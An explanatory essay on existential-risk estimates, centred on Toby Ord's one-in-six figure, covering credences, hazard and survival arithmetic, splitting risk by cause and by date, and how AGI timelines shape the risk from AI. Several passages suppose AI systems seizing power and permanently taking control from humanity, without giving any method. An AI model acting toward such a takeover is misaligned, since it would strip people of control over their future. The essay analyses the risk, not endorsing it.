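# Existential risk by cause and by date, and what assuming survival does to AI timelines

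## What an existential-risk figure measures

An existential risk is a risk of an event that would destroy humanity's long-term potential. The clearest case is human extinction, but the term also covers a collapse of civilisation from which people never recover and a permanent loss of control over the future. The philosopher Nick Bostrom appears to have introduced the term in 2002, according to *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, and a small field of philosophers and risk analysts has since tried to estimate the risk. The best-known estimate is from *The Precipice* (2020), in which the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord put the total risk at one in six over the next hundred years.

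To interpret Ord's "one in six", a reader needs to know which outcomes he counted, over what period, and how hard he assumed people will try to prevent them. Two people who agree completely about how the world works can still give different totals if they settle one of these points differently.

### Which outcomes count

An existential catastrophe destroys humanity's long-term potential, through extinction, unrecoverable collapse or permanent loss of control over the future. Ord's figure covers all of these, but readers often take it as the probability of extinction alone. *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction* (2023), an article by a data scientist, makes this mistake in its headline, although its opening paragraph uses the right term.

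The probability of existential catastrophe can be much higher than the probability of extinction. Suppose that AI systems come to run the world's governments, armies and industries, and that no person or group can ever take the power back. Nobody dies in the takeover, and people live on for thousands of years, perhaps comfortably, but they no longer control what happens to the world. This is an existential catastrophe without extinction. Now consider a forecaster, with invented numbers, who gives a 12% chance to a permanent AI takeover of any kind this century and thinks the AI systems would kill everyone in a quarter of such cases. Based on the same beliefs, she would answer 3% if asked about extinction by AI and 12% if asked about existential catastrophe from AI.

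The category's boundaries are less clear than the definition suggests. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points out that humanity will inevitably die out, if only because the universe will run down, so only premature extinction can count. The replacement of *Homo sapiens* by other intelligent and sentient beings, including ones that humans had made, would not necessarily be a loss either. Ord similarly extends "humanity" to any new kinds of moral agents that humans give rise to, in a passage quoted in *Are existential risks just about humanity*. Whether a future in which AI holds power is a catastrophe therefore depends on what the AI systems are like and what they do with the future.

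An existential-risk figure also depends on how much must be lost for a catastrophe to count as existential. One of Greaves's candidate definitions requires the loss of a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future, and she allows that "large" might reasonably mean 90% or 50%. Forecasters rarely state a threshold.

### Over what period, and with how much effort

Ord has described the period covered by his one-in-six estimate in two ways. In an interview with Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, he spoke of the chance that humanity fails to get through "this century", which ends in 2100. In the University of Oxford's *We're All Playing Russian Roulette*, he spoke of the next hundred years, which end in 2120 if counted from 2020. If the risk were spread evenly, one in six over a hundred years would be about 14% over eighty.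 The difference is small compared with the other uncertainties, but it grows if much of the risk falls late in the period and disappears if nearly all of it falls early.

A forecaster also has to decide when a catastrophe happens. Ord dates it to the point of no return. He explained to Wiblin and colleagues that, for an asteroid, this would be the last moment at which a deflection programme or a stockpile of food could still have worked, which may be long before the impact. Greaves reaches a similar view through a thought experiment in which a dictatorship takes over the world and uses advanced AI to make itself impossible to overthrow. Only its inner circle knows this, and everyone else goes on organising resistance. On the view Greaves prefers, the catastrophe occurs at the takeover, even though the public gets the evidence only later. Dating a catastrophe this way puts it earlier than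 dating it by deaths or by public recognition, and with AI the gap could be years.

An existential-risk figure also depends on how much effort it assumes people will make to reduce the risk. Ord's one in six is his best guess all things considered, and it includes his expectation that governments and others will respond as the dangers become harder to ignore. He told Wiblin and colleagues that his figure would be about one in three under business as usual, with the world still mostly ignoring these risks. Ord holds both numbers at once, but a reader who met them in separate places could easily mistake them for a disagreement.

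Both conventions have problems. Business as usual, as Ord conceded, is hard to define, because it could mean today's level of effort or today's trend in effort. An all-things-considered estimate has to allow for the possibility that people will act on the estimate itself. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed 67 published claims about 13 kinds of hazard. They chose to read the claims, in general, as assuming that people will keep reducing risk about as much as they did when the estimate was made. They suspect that this usually overstates future risk because it leaves out new technology and better governance, though they add that economic development can also make global systems more fragile.

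### What a credence in a single event means

Ord's one in six is a credence, a person's degree of belief in a claim, stated as a probability. Someone with that credence in a catastrophe thinks it is about as likely as rolling a three on a fair die.

The die's probability reflects a frequency that anyone can measure by rolling it a thousand times and counting the threes. Each day's weather happens only once, but a forecaster issues many forecasts. *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction* explains that one can collect all the days for which she gave a one-in-six chance of rain and see whether it rained on about a sixth of them. If it did, her forecasts are well calibrated. Forecasts of existential catastrophe can't be checked this way, because such a catastrophe has never happened and can happen at most once. If it takes the form of extinction, nobody will be left to check the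 forecasts.

Surviving the century would also be weak evidence about which estimate was right. A risk of one in six implies an 83% chance of survival, and a risk of one in a thousand implies 99.9%. If humanity survives, the evidence favours the lower estimate by a ratio of only 1.2 to 1, which is hardly enough to persuade anyone who had a reason for the higher one.

Past frequencies help in estimating the risk from some causes. Jean-Marc Salotti used the record of impacts on the Moon to calculate odds of about one in 300 million for an extinction-level asteroid strike in the next century. Ord's figure for asteroids is one in a million. The two differ by a factor of 300, partly because they aren't estimates of quite the same thing. Where there is no record, analysts build models, whose results can differ far more. Beard and colleagues describe two estimates, both from the same simple model,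 of the danger that influenza research will set off a global pandemic. They differ by a factor of more than ten million.

The forecaster can still be tested. A commenter on MichaelA's *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* (2020) suggests checking a person's calibration on other sets of events, seeing how much it varies between sets, and hoping that it carries over. This approach relies heavily on that hope, since skill at forecasting next year's elections may or may not extend to existential risk.

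A credence still isn't arbitrary, because other people can examine and dispute the reasons for it. Greaves distinguishes credence from evidential probability, which is how likely a claim is on a given body of evidence, whether or not anyone has worked that out correctly. A credence can be too high or too low by that standard. She also considers objective chance, a feature of the situation itself, which President Kennedy may have meant when he put the odds of all-out nuclear war in the Cuban Missile Crisis between one in three and even. The figures people give for existential risk are nearly always credences. Ord offers his as a guide to the right order of magnitude and warns that each could easily be three times higher or lower. MichaelA thought even that range showed surprising confidence for such a subject.

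A credence depends on evidence as well as on the world, so it can fall either because the risk has been reduced or because people have learned that the danger was smaller than they feared. Ord's *The Precipice Revisited* gives an example of each from climate change. Humanity's efforts have put carbon emissions on a lower path than they would otherwise have followed, which reduced the risk. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change also narrowed its likely range for the warming that a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. That made extreme warming look less probable, although the climate itself was no safer than before.

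### Cumulative risk, hazard and survival

One in six is a cumulative risk, the probability that a catastrophe happens at some point within a stated period. It does not show when in that period the catastrophe is likely to happen. Working that out requires the hazard rate, which is the probability of a catastrophe in the next short interval, given that none has happened yet.

The words "given that" mark a conditional probability, the probability of one thing assuming another is true. Calculating it means keeping only the futures in which the assumption holds and rescaling their probabilities to sum to one. Ord explained to Wiblin and colleagues that he got his 10% figure for AI by multiplying about a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century by a 20% chance that, if they do, humanity loses control of its future. Both the 20% and the 10% are Ord's numbers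 for the danger from AI, but only the 20% assumes that the technology arrives, so the assumption has to be stated.

The hazard rate leads directly to the survival probability, the chance of getting through to a given date without a catastrophe. Divide time into periods and write h₁ for the hazard in the first, h₂ for the hazard in the second, and so on. To survive t periods, humanity has to survive each in turn, so

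S(t) = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₜ)

and the cumulative risk is 1 − S(t).

A hazard of 2% a decade gives a cumulative risk of 18.3% over ten decades, because the chance of surviving all ten is 0.98 to the tenth power, or 81.7%. Multiplying 2% by ten gives 20%, which slightly overstates the risk.

| Decade | Hazard, given survival so far | Chance that the catastrophe falls in this decade | Cumulative risk by its end |
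|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2.00% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 2% | 1.96% | 4.0% |
| 5 | 2% | 1.84% | 9.6% |
| 10 | 2% | 1.67% | 18.3% |

The third column accounts for the missing 1.7 points. The hazard stays at 2%, but it applies only to futures that are still intact, and there are fewer of those each decade. Adding the hazards together would count some futures as lost twice.

The correction hardly matters when the hazards are small and the periods few, but it matters a great deal over long stretches. If the risk had been 1% in each of the roughly 2,000 centuries humanity has existed, its chance of lasting this long would have been about two in a billion. This is part of why Ord thinks the risk from natural causes must be far below 1% a century.

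The same total can also result from very different patterns of risk over time. A world with an 18.3% hazard in its first decade and none in the next nine has the same cumulative risk over the century as the steady world in the table. But people who reach the second decade of that world face no further existential risk that century, while those in the steady world still have nearly all of the risk ahead of them.

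### AGI, timelines and bottlenecks

The world with all its risk in one decade is an extreme case of a bottleneck, a limited period of high risk after which risk is expected to be much lower if humanity survives. Ord's "Precipice" is one such period. He argues that it cannot last because, at such levels of risk, humanity either fails or reduces the danger. At a risk of one in six per century, the chance of surviving four centuries is slightly under half. The "time of perils" is the more specific claim that humanity is in a bottleneck now and that risk will later fall to a very low level.

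Much of the discussion of when the danger will come focuses on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work humans can. Forecasters define AGI differently, so a date means little without its definition. In this field, a timeline is a probability distribution over the date when AGI, or AI of comparable effect, arrives. Someone might give it a 20% chance of arriving within five years, 50% within fifteen and 80% within forty (these numbers are also invented). People often quote the median, here fifteen years, as though it were the whole forecast. The remaining 20% covers later dates and the possibility that AGI never arrives, including futures in which another catastrophe strikes before anyone builds it.

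A total like Ord's leaves open which causes make it up and whether their separate risks can simply be added together. It also leaves open how much of the risk falls in the next few decades, whether it builds up year by year or comes all at once with a new technology, and whether the danger falls once humanity gets through the arrival of advanced AI. If most of the danger is in the next few decades, it also matters which predictions are worth making now and whether to plan mainly for AGI that arrives early. A forecast that puts AGI in a distant decade assumes that people will still be there to build it, so we also have to ask how assuming survival affects the date.

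## Dividing the total by cause

Ord published a separate estimate for each cause alongside his total of one in six. Michael Aird, writing as MichaelA in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, knew of no other single source that covered nearly as much. Aird (2020) also compiled a database that lists most of Ord's estimates beside other people's. The estimates below cover the hundred years from 2020. "Anthropogenic" means caused by human activity.

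| Cause | Ord's 2020 estimate | As a percentage | Share of the sum of all rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 10% | 53% |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 3.3% | 18% |
| Unforeseen anthropogenic risks | 1 in 30 | 3.3% | 18% |
| Other anthropogenic risks | 1 in 50 | 2% | 11% |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.5% |
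| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.05% |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.05% |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.0005% |

The top four rows account for about 98% of the risk. The estimated risk from engineered pandemics is more than 300 times that from natural ones because, as Ord told Wiblin and colleagues, evolution favours deadliness only so far as it helps a pathogen spread. A weapons programme or a murderous cult may instead aim to kill as many people as possible.

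More than a quarter of the risk is in two catch-all rows. One of them, "other anthropogenic risks", covers dystopian scenarios, nanotechnology, microbes brought back from other planets, aliens and radical scientific experiments. These five share 2%, an average of 0.4% each, so Ord must think at least one of them is several times more dangerous than nuclear war. Aird was surprised by this, and also that Ord gave "other environmental damage", such as resource depletion and biodiversity loss, the same risk as nuclear war.

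The estimate for unforeseen risks is harder to assess, because nobody can study a danger they haven't thought of. Tobias, a commenter on Aird's essay, objected that if unforeseen risks had a 3% chance of causing extinction, smaller disasters from unexpected sources should be fairly common, and they aren't. Others replied that most unforeseen risks probably depend on technology that doesn't exist yet, so their smaller versions couldn't have happened either. The history of nuclear weapons gives the estimate some support. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that the weapons date from 1945, but scientists did not think of nuclear winter, the main way a nuclear war might threaten everyone, until 1982 and 1983.

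### Ord's revisions in 2024

Ord discussed the table again in a February 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, but declined to give new numbers. He had rounded the old ones, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and thought none of the four risks he reviewed had changed that much, but he did say which way they had moved. Climate risk was down, for the reasons about emissions and warming given above, although a commenter on the talk noted that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had also lowered the temperatures at which it expects various kinds of damage.

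Nuclear risk had risen. Russia had invaded Ukraine, and the last major arms treaty between Russia and the United States was due to expire in February 2026. The MacArthur Foundation, which had supplied about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction, had left the field. Ord had put the risk at only one in a thousand partly because scientists knew of no way for a war with existing arsenals to cause extinction, but he now expected the arsenals to grow.

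He saw large changes in both directions on pandemics. Several Covid vaccines were ready within a year, though experts had expected them to take at least a couple of years. But governments spent little to prepare for the next pandemic, and risky pathogen research continued much as before.

His verdict on AI was also mixed. The leading systems of 2020 were game-playing agents trained to beat an opponent, and his book described the danger from agents of that kind. The language models that replaced them are not inherently agents, and their training text contains a lot of information about human values. Ord correctly expected that people would be able to build powerful agents out of them. He considered the race between large companies bad and the new government interest good, but did not say which mattered more.

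### From the rows to the total

The rows sum to 19.0%, but Ord's stated total is one in six, or 16.7%. Simple addition overstates the total because it counts twice any future in which two of the catastrophes would have happened. If the risks are independent, so that knowing about one tells you nothing about the others, the total is one minus the chance of escaping them all:

1 − (0.9 × 0.967 × 0.967 × 0.98 × …) = 17.8%

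The remaining gap could come from positive correlation, meaning that one catastrophe is more likely in futures where another would occur. A world that handles AI recklessly probably handles biotechnology recklessly too. If the risk in each row stays fixed, positive correlation lowers the total because more of the catastrophes fall in the same futures, which leaves more futures with none. The total would be 10% if every other catastrophe occurred only in futures that AI would have ruined anyway, and the full 19% if no two could occur in the same future.

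Realistic correlation changes the total much less than this range suggests. Suppose that half of all possible futures are careless, with every risk at 1.8 times Ord's figure, and half are careful, with every risk at a fifth of it, so that the average of each row is unchanged. The total risk is 30.6% in a careless future and 3.8% in a careful one, which averages 17.2%. Even a ninefold difference in each risk therefore lowers the total by only 0.6 points. The rounding matters more, since changing the AI row alone by Ord's factor of three would move the total much further, so one cannot infer from 16.7% how strongly Ord thinks the risks are correlated.

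Correlation does matter a great deal when choosing how to reduce risk. In the invented example, turning careless futures into careful ones would cut the total by more than three quarters, which is more than eliminating the danger from AI would. Ord calls a condition that raises other risks a risk factor. He estimated to Wiblin and colleagues that ruling out war between great powers would remove about a tenth of all existential risk this century, or more than one and a half percentage points. That is several times the nuclear, climate and environmental rows combined, yet great-power war has no row of its own. He added that the effects of risk factors overlap, so they need not sum to the total.

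### Which cause strikes first

Humanity's potential can be destroyed only once, so if one cause destroys it, no other can. Statisticians call such causes competing risks. They also occur in medicine, where a patient who dies of a heart attack cannot later die of cancer.

"The risk from AI" can therefore mean either the probability that AI strikes before any other cause or the probability that it would strike if nothing else could. Suppose, with deliberately large numbers, that AI and engineered pandemics would each destroy humanity's potential in half of all futures if the other did not exist, and that the two are independent and equally likely to come first. One or the other then strikes in 75% of futures, and each is the first to strike in 37.5%. The risk from AI is 37.5% in the first sense and 50% in the second.

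The chance that a given cause actually strikes in a given period is the chance of having survived everything until then, multiplied by that cause's own hazard in the period:

P(cause j strikes in period k) = S(k − 1) × hⱼ,ₖ

Here S is the survival probability from the previous section and hⱼ,ₖ is the hazard from cause j in period k, with periods short enough that two causes almost never strike in the same one. Adding these chances over all periods gives the probability that cause j is the one that strikes. Adding those probabilities over all causes gives the cumulative risk exactly, with nothing counted twice. The probabilities that each cause would strike if it were the only one do not add up to the cumulative risk.

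When risks are as small as Ord estimates, the chance that a cause would strike if it were the only danger is close to the chance that it strikes first. If his estimates are chances of the first kind, and the hazards are independent and steady over the century, AI strikes first in 9.6% of futures and something else does in 8.3%. If all the danger from AI came before the other dangers, AI would strike first in the full 10%. If it all came afterwards, AI would strike first in 9.1%, because another catastrophe would already have happened in some futures.

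AI's share of the total varies more, because people can also choose different denominators.

| How AI's share is calculated | Share |
|---|---|
| AI's 10% divided by Ord's stated total | 60% |
| AI's 10% divided by the total if risks are independent | 56% |
| Chance that AI strikes first, with steady hazards, divided by the same total | 54% |
| AI's 10% divided by the sum of the rows | 53% |
| Fall in the independent total if the danger from AI did not exist | 51% |

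So "AI is 60% of the risk" is correct for Ord's table under one method and an overstatement under the other four. The methods' answers differ more as the risks get larger. Somebody who puts both AI and engineered pandemics at 50% can't say what share of the total comes from AI without also saying which tends to come first.

More evidence might not settle the matter. In *A nonidentifiability aspect of the problem of competing risks* (1975), the statistician Anastasios Tsiatis proved that records of when each failure happened and what caused it are not enough to work out how likely each cause would have been to strike on its own. For any pattern of dependence between the causes, a model with independent causes would produce exactly the same records. To estimate those likelihoods, an analyst has to add an assumption, such as independence, that cannot be tested with the records.

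Suppose we had records of a thousand civilisations like ours, of which AI destroyed 100, engineered pandemics destroyed 80, and 820 survived. These records don't determine how many pandemics would have destroyed if AI had been impossible. If the civilisations lost to AI were the reckless ones, and pandemics would have destroyed them all soon afterwards, the number is 180. If those civilisations were otherwise safe, it is 80. If the causes are independent and AI always comes first, pandemics destroyed 80 of the 900 civilisations that survived AI, so they would have destroyed about 89 of the full thousand.

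There are no such records for existential risk, only credences. A forecaster can still draw on other knowledge, such as how laboratories work or whether the same institutions oversee both technologies. But any estimate of how much safer the world would be without AI includes a judgement about how the causes are related, and forecasters rarely state that judgement.

### What the AI estimate contains

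Ord reached his 10% for AI by multiplying a 50% chance that AI more intelligent than humanity arrives this century by a 20% chance of catastrophe if it does, and either estimate can change without the other. He told Wiblin and colleagues that the 50% was consistent with what he knew of the field and with surveys of AI experts and the public. For the 20%, he pointed out that people working to align such systems with human values were finding it extremely difficult and were not very hopeful.

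Separating the two parts shows how changing one of them changes the estimate. Raising the chance of arrival this century to 90%, while keeping Ord's 20% chance of catastrophe given arrival, gives 18% for AI alone, which is more than Ord's total for all causes. Keeping the 50% chance of arrival but lowering the chance of catastrophe given arrival to 4% gives 2%. Ord said in the interview that he would not regard 2% as very different from his own 10%, since it takes little evidence to move such an uncertain estimate by a factor of five, and people should do much the same things in either case. But putting 2% into the table reduces AI's share of the sum from 53% to 18%, and leaves engineered pandemics and unforeseen risks tied for the largest share.

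Some people disagree with Ord by much more than a factor of five. Aird records an estimate of 0.05% from James Fodor, who was responding to Ord and considered one pathway to disaster. If Fodor shared Ord's 50% for arrival, his estimate would imply a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe given arrival, compared with Ord's one in five.

It is also unclear which catastrophes Ord meant to count. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, Aird noted that the table has a single row for AI, labelled "unaligned artificial intelligence", and that he could not find a precise definition of the term. He listed five things it might cover:

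- AI systems that do not even try to do what their operators want, and may seize power.
- AI systems that do try, and make a catastrophic mistake.
- AI systems that faithfully serve a malicious or power-hungry operator, which is usually called misuse.
- AI systems that pursue the values people think they hold, when those differ from what people truly value or would value after reflection.
- AI systems that are not agents at all but do structural harm as a side effect, for example by destabilising the strategies that keep nuclear powers from attacking each other.

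Ord's chapter on AI is mostly about systems that seize power. He also mentions deliberate misuse and people gradually handing over control until they no longer determine their future, but he doesn't say whether his 10% includes these risks. Aird saw three possibilities. The figure might cover everything on the list, it might cover only part of the list because Ord thought the rest negligible, or Ord might have left out some substantial risks without estimating them. In the last case, the total risk from AI is greater than 10%. Aird tentatively thought that at least the first four kinds of failure matter, and that none of them outweighs the other three combined. If he is right, an estimate of the risk from power-seizing AI alone could miss half the danger or more.

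The categories overlap. For example, a permanent dictatorship that holds power through AI surveillance and AI weapons could count as AI misuse or as a dystopian scenario under "other anthropogenic risks." If Ord counted it in one category and a reader counts it in the other, they will disagree about AI's share of the risk even if they agree on how likely each scenario is.

The same problem affects comparisons between people. Aird's database lists the AI alignment researchers Rohin Shah at about 5% and Paul Christiano at about 10%, which look close to Ord's figure. But Aird takes Shah's number to cover only AI that works against humans, and Christiano was estimating how much a failure to align AI reduces the expected value of the future. Some forecasters would count a failure that loses half of that value as a full catastrophe, but it would count as half of one on Christiano's measure.

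### When AI works through another cause

Some catastrophes belong to two rows under any definition. Ord said in 2024 that language models were making it easier for people with bad intentions to learn how to engineer and spread new pathogens. Very few people want to do this, but the more people who can, the more likely it is that one of them will. If somebody uses an AI system to design a pathogen and the pandemic permanently destroys civilisation, both AI and an engineered pandemic caused the catastrophe.

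An analyst can assign such cases to the last cause in the chain, here the pathogen, or can estimate how much risk would disappear if a given cause did not exist. Suppose the risk from AI acting directly is 10% and the risk from engineered pandemics is 3%, with one of those three points depending on help from AI. Suppose also, for simplicity, that no two of these catastrophes would occur in the same future, so the total is 13%. AI accounts for 10 points, or 77% of the total, under the first method. It accounts for 11 points, or 85%, under the second, because removing AI would also prevent the AI-assisted pandemics. Engineered pandemics account for 3 points under the second method. The two causes then add up to 14 points instead of 13, because removing either one would prevent the AI-assisted pandemics.

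Both methods are valid, but they suit different decisions. Someone deciding whether to fund vaccines needs to know how much of the risk involves pathogens, wherever they come from, while someone deciding whether AI companies should restrict what their models explain about biology needs to know how much of the pandemic risk depends on AI. The removal method also has to count a cause's good effects, because a world without AI would lose whatever help AI gives in detecting outbreaks and developing treatments.

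Links between causes don't always add much risk. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that he doubts stories in which two separate disasters coincide, because two independent disasters that each have a one-in-a-hundred chance would both happen only one time in 10,000. A link matters more when a likely condition makes a large risk somewhat larger. Ord suggested that an ordinary amount of climate change might strain governments enough to raise the danger from AI and engineered pandemics by a tenth. A tenth of his estimates for those two risks is over one percentage point, more than ten times his estimate of the direct existential risk from climate change. By the same reasoning, AI that made nuclear war twice as likely would add only a tenth of a point to Ord's total, unless the war in turn made other catastrophes more likely.

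### Whether the largest estimate is too high

The largest numbers in Ord's table belong to the causes with the least precedent. When Arden Koehler, one of the interviewers, asked him about this, Ord agreed that the connection was strong. A long record usually confirms that a risk is low, but without one the risk could still be high. He added that new evidence could change the large, uncertain estimates most.

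The blogger titotal (2026), in *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, argued that this pattern is a reason to distrust the top of the list. The argument relies on the optimizer's curse, which is the tendency for the highest of several uncertain estimates to be too high, even if the estimator has no bias. An estimate can rank first because the danger is large or because the estimator made a large error upwards. Suppose that one threat truly has a 1% chance of ending humanity and another has 0.25%. If the estimator puts the first at 1.1% and the second at 2%, the smaller threat ranks first with an estimate eight times too high.

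To estimate how large the effect might be, titotal simulated a researcher who examines 100 threats. Each threat's true probability is drawn from a power law with a minimum of one in ten million, in which a threat ten times as probable is roughly a tenth as common. The researcher's estimate is the true probability multiplied by a random error, which is as likely to be too low as too high and stays within a factor of 100 about 68% of the time. The researcher then reports the highest estimate. Over several thousand runs, the median overestimate of the top threat was a factor of about 60,000. In one run, the researcher put the top threat at 6.64% when its true probability was 0.00002%. If Ord's 10% for AI were too high by a factor of 50,000, the true probability would be two in a million, close to his figure for asteroids.

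The size of the overestimate depends heavily on the settings. With 10 threats instead of 100, it falls to a factor of about 1,000, and with 1,000 threats it rises to about a million. Each tenfold increase in the typical error makes the overestimate roughly 100 times larger. If the researcher has an optimistic bias that makes every threat look a thousand times smaller on average, the estimate for the threat that looks largest is still about ten times too high. Several favourable settings together can remove the effect.

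In the comments, dan.pandori argued that the model's settings explain the whole result, since the true dangers span about two orders of magnitude while the errors span eight. titotal replied by rerunning the model with more variety among the true dangers and a typical error of about a factor of 30, and the median overestimate fell to a factor of a little over 100. That correction is still large, but hundreds of times smaller than the one in the title.

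The size of the typical error matters most. If it is a factor of three, as Ord allowed for, and the true dangers follow titotal's original distribution, the median overestimate of the top threat cannot exceed a factor of about 3.3, however many threats the researcher ranks. (The limit is e raised to the power σ², where σ is the standard deviation of the error in natural logarithms, here about 1.1.) Dividing Ord's 10% for AI by that limit gives about 3%. A typical error of a factor of ten raises the limit to a factor of about 200. A factor of three may well be too small, since titotal points to surveys in which the highest and lowest answers to one question differ by eleven orders of magnitude. But that range includes the most extreme respondents, and dan.pandori noted that combining many people's estimates should cancel some of the error.

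Another commenter, Jack_S, objected that the model leaves almost no room for a very dangerous threat. With the original settings, the chance that even one of the 100 threats has a true probability of 1% or more is about one in a thousand. A researcher in that world who sees an estimate of 10% should assume it is a mistake, but people who argue over AI disagree about whether our world is like that. titotal concedes that the power law is the weakest part of the argument, and chose it because the severity of earthquakes, wars and terrorist attacks roughly follows one. But that pattern holds among events of one kind, and may be a poor guide to how the probability of extinction varies between causes as different as asteroids and AI.

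Jack_S also doubted that AI ranked first because of a chance error. He argued that several people identified the danger independently, often well before anyone ranked or quantified it, and that others were persuaded by the arguments and later by the behaviour of real systems. By contrast, titotal attributed the agreement to a small, closely connected community that made an early overestimate and passed it on. Data cannot easily settle this disagreement. As titotal pointed out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, a trend line drawn through deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a tiny risk of extinction, but it would describe current systems and not the future ones that people worry about.

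The argument has more force when it compares causes. In another version of the model, half the threats were "speculative", with estimates typically off by a factor of 100, and half were "grounded", with estimates typically off by a factor of ten. The top speculative threat seemed 175 times as dangerous as the top grounded one but was actually about a quarter as dangerous. Ord rates AI 100 times as dangerous as nuclear war, and AI is clearly the more speculative of the two. As the commenter MaxReith pointed out, if every estimate is equally uncertain, the highest is still the best guess at the greatest danger, even after a large correction. If some estimates are more uncertain than others, the correction can change the order. titotal does not claim that Ord should rank nuclear war above AI, because that depends on how much less certain Ord is about AI.

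## Dividing the total by date

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguished state risks, which come from being in a vulnerable condition, from step risks, which come from making a particular change. Asteroids pose a state risk because one could strike in any year for as long as humanity has no defence against them. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in almost every field, poses a step risk because the danger comes mainly when somebody first creates it. Ord calls step risks transition risks. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *State vs. step risk*, Bostrom seems to have originated the distinction, though a few mentions predate his book.

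On a graph of cumulative risk by year, a steady state risk is a line that climbs from the start. It is almost straight at first, then slowly flattens because humanity is less likely to have survived to each later year. A transition risk is a line that stays flat until the change happens, jumps, and then stays flat again. If creating superintelligence carries a 20% risk and happens in 2035, the line is at zero through 2034 and at 20% afterwards.

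Forecasters don't know the year. Sandberg (2017), in *Survivorship curves and existential risk*, explained that an uncertain date turns the jump into a gentler slope of the same total height. If superintelligence is certain to arrive within twenty years and equally likely in each, the line climbs one point a year and then stops. Until it stops, it looks much like the line for a state risk. But delaying the transition by ten years only moves the climb to the right, unless the wait makes the transition itself safer or more dangerous. Ten more years of exposure to a state risk would increase the total risk.

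In Ord's table, nuclear war, climate change, other environmental damage and the natural causes are state risks, and they add up to about 0.3% a century. Nearly all the rest comes from new technology, which *State vs. step risk* takes to suggest that most existential risk comes from entering new conditions rather than remaining in old ones. The line between the two isn't always clear, because a transition can create a new state risk. Learning to engineer a pandemic is a transition, but once thousands of people can do it, the danger returns every year until somebody finds a defence.

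State risks may also build up more slowly than their average rate implies. A commenter on *Existential risk modelling with continuous time Markov* pointed out that Ord's estimates include uncertainty about the rate. A steady hazard of 2% a decade gives a cumulative risk of 18.3% over ten decades. If the hazard is instead either 4% or zero, with even odds, the average in the first decade is still 2%, but the cumulative risk is 16.8%. People who survived all ten decades would estimate the hazard at 1.6%, because their survival makes it more likely that the hazard was zero all along.

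### Multiplying arrival by risk

The date of a transition risk depends on the date of the transition. To spread the risk from AI over time, divide the future into periods, multiply the chance that AGI arrives in each period by the chance of catastrophe if it arrives then, and add the results:

Risk from AI = the sum over all periods k of P(AGI arrives in k) × P(catastrophe, given that AGI arrives in k)

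This applies the method Ord used when he multiplied 50% by 20% to each period separately. The chances of arrival have to allow for futures in which another catastrophe comes first.

Lifland (2022), in *Forecasting thread*, asked users of the Effective Altruism Forum how the risk varies with the date of AGI, which no earlier survey he knew of had covered. One answer gave these numbers:

| AGI arrives | Chance of arrival | Chance of catastrophe if it arrives then | Contribution to the total | Running total |
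|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 1% | 65% | 0.65% | 0.65% |
| 2025–2030 | 8% | 60% | 4.80% | 5.45% |
| 2030–2040 | 28% | 55% | 15.40% | 20.85% |
| 2040–2060 | 25% | 50% | 12.50% | 33.35% |
| After 2060 | 38% | 45% | 17.10% | 50.45% |

One person made these estimates in September 2022, and the first period has already passed, so they are more useful as an illustration of the method than as a forecast. About 21 of the 50 points fall before 2040. The risk is highest in the 2030s, at 1.5 points a year, compared with about one point a year in the late 2020s and 0.6 in the two decades after 2040.

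Of the total risk, 20.85 percentage points fall before 2040 and 29.6 fall after. The world survives to 2040 in 79.15% of futures, so the remaining risk for a world that gets there is 29.6 divided by 79.15, or about 37%. This figure averages two situations. If AGI has already arrived and gone well, the remaining risk from AI is zero under this method. If AGI hasn't arrived, which is the case in 63% of futures, the remaining risk is 29.6 divided by 63, or 47%, only slightly lower than the risk at the start.

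How the table divides the risk by date depends almost entirely on when AGI is likely to arrive. The risk given arrival only varies from 65% to 45%, so a different timeline shifts risk between periods without changing the total much. Suppose another forecaster accepts the numbers in the third column but gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving in 2025–2030, 35% in the 2030s, 15% in 2040–2060 and 10% later. Her total is 55%, five points higher than the table's, but 43 points of her total fall before 2040, compared with 21 in the table.

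The respondent explained why the risk given arrival falls so slowly. In 10% of futures, ordinary safety efforts are enough to align AI, and the date hardly matters. In another 20%, people succeed mostly through hard technical work, and more time for that work probably helps. In a further 20%, they also need governments and companies to coordinate on slowing down, and the effect of more time is unclear because the leading developers might by then be people who don't care about alignment.

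The arrival column adds up to 100%, so it gives no probability to AGI never arriving. If eight of the 38 percentage points in the last row belong to "never", the total falls by 3.6 points, all from the period after 2060.

### Where the peak in 2040 came from

Contributors to a 2020 thread on LessWrong, a forum with a long history of discussing AI risk, posted probability distributions for the date of an existential catastrophe from any cause. They had posted eight by late September. The average distribution gave a 19.3% chance of a catastrophe before 2120, with the greatest risk in 2040.

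The peak mostly reflects forecasts of when AGI will arrive. One contributor started with a distribution for AGI's arrival, added a probably short delay before something like superintelligence, and multiplied by the chance that it would turn out badly, which averaged about 50% and fell over time as people learned what they were doing. Another multiplied an AGI timeline by 50% and added a small constant risk for everything else. A third slightly lowered Ord's estimate of one in six and gave more weight to the years when AGI seemed most likely to arrive. Agreement among such forecasts is therefore weak evidence about when the danger will come, because an error in the AGI forecasts they drew on would shift them all in the same direction.

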